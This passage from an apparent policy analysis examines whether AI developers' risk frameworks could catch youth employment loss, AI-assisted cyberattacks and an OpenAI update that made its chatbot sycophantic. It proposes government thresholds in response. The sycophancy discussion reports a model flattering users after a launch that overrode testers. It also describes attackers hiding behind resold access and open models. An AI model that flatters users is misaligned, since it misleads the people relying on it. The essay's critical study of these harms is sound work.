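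None of these studies could attribute an effect to a particular model, because they measure exposure by occupation. A translator gets the same exposure score whether her employer uses ChatGPT, Claude or no AI. The American study also uses Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude, but only to classify occupations, not to identify which employers were Anthropic's customers.

Better records would not entirely solve the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note several difficulties with studies that compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Firms that adopt AI may already differ from the others. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to improve, before it has bought any. And if a firm uses AI to win customers from a competitor, the competitor may hire fewer people without using AI itself.

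The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no threshold for employment, and setting one would have been difficult even with a broader assessment before release. A developer could estimate how many tasks its new model can complete, but it could not have predicted its own share of the 19% gap, which built up over three and a half years as many companies released models.

A government could use the same figures after release. The Stanford researchers plan to update their main results every month, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). A labour ministry could promise to subsidise the hiring of people under 26 whenever the gap stayed above 15% for a year, whatever the cause. It would have to fix the formula in advance, because different measures give different gaps. For the July 2025 data, the researchers first emphasised a gap of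 13%, which adjusted for changes at individual firms, and now emphasise the simpler figure of 15%. Only the simpler figure would have crossed a 14% threshold.

### Cheaper cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a standard narrow risk, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all assess them. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had shown "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

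Some of the clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). At that rate, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times as many as a spring month. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, though not all did. An attack on one shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

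Capability thresholds are poorly suited to this kind of increase. Suppose a gang has $10,000 to spend on attacks that cost $100 each and succeed 2% of the time. It can make 100 attempts and expect two successes. If AI cuts the cost to $10 and the success rate stays the same, the gang can make 1,000 attempts and expect about 20 successes, although no single attack is more sophisticated. OpenAI's criteria include lower cost as a new risk. But its tiers mostly describe abilities, so a cheap model that helps with known methods could stay in the lowest tier unless it also automated whole attacks.

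Resold access causes a different problem by hiding who is using a model. The developer of a closed model can see which accounts send requests, but an account may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. If the developer closes the account, the reseller can open another, and in the meantime the attackers can switch to an open model, where no developer can see their requests.

Each developer could test its own model carefully and still miss the combined effect, like the ten developers whose models together caused a rise that none of them would have allowed alone. Closed-model developers can still take useful steps, such as verifying the identity of heavy users and looking for accounts that behave like resellers. Open-model developers can leave out dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. But none of them could have measured the increase that the British and Japanese authorities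 reported.

Those authorities could set a threshold for the total. Japan normally had under 200 reports a month, so its regulator might have chosen a threshold of 400, which October's reports would have reached in about eight days if they arrived evenly. The response could include identity checks at every company selling access to capable models, and a deadline for businesses to install urgent security updates. The deadline might well do more good than the identity checks, because the British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A deadline would also work against attackers who use models that no regulator can reach.

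### Which harms a longer list would have caught

A harm is evidence against a short list of risks only if adding it would have given the developer something to test and a reason to act. Sycophancy meets this standard because OpenAI alone controlled the update and could have compared it with the previous version. Youth employment does not, because a developer that added it would still have had no way to measure its own model's effect. The cyberattacks were already on the list, so a longer list would not have helped.

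Defenders of narrow scope can reasonably argue that suitable institutions dealt with each harm, even sycophancy, so frameworks such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could stay focused on catastrophes. OpenAI found the sycophancy problem through ordinary product monitoring and reversed the update within days, then added tests without changing the framework. The lawsuits against Character.AI put pressure on companies to protect children, and the EU's Code of Practice now requires developers to report serious harm to mental health. The sycophantic update also probably did not come near the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

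The reply is weaker on timing and authority. Product monitoring worked only after the update had reached the public, and the same product process had overruled uneasy testers before the launch. OpenAI admits that its review of model behaviour was less robust and formalised than its review of the risks it tracked. Sycophancy needed a test and somebody with a duty to stop the launch, though it did not need to be listed alongside biological weapons. OpenAI could provide both in its product rules or its safety framework, and which document it chooses matters much less than whether the rule is binding.

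A harm that affects a small fraction of users can still reach OpenAI's level of severity. A chatbot with 500 million users that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each year would harm 5,000 people a year. California's test would exclude these harms because they would not come from a single incident.

The defenders' reply does little to address the harm to young people's jobs. A product test can't measure a hiring decision, and a 23-year-old who never got an interview has no obvious company to sue. Only a government could respond to an economy-wide gap in employment, and it would first have to decide how large a gap to accept.
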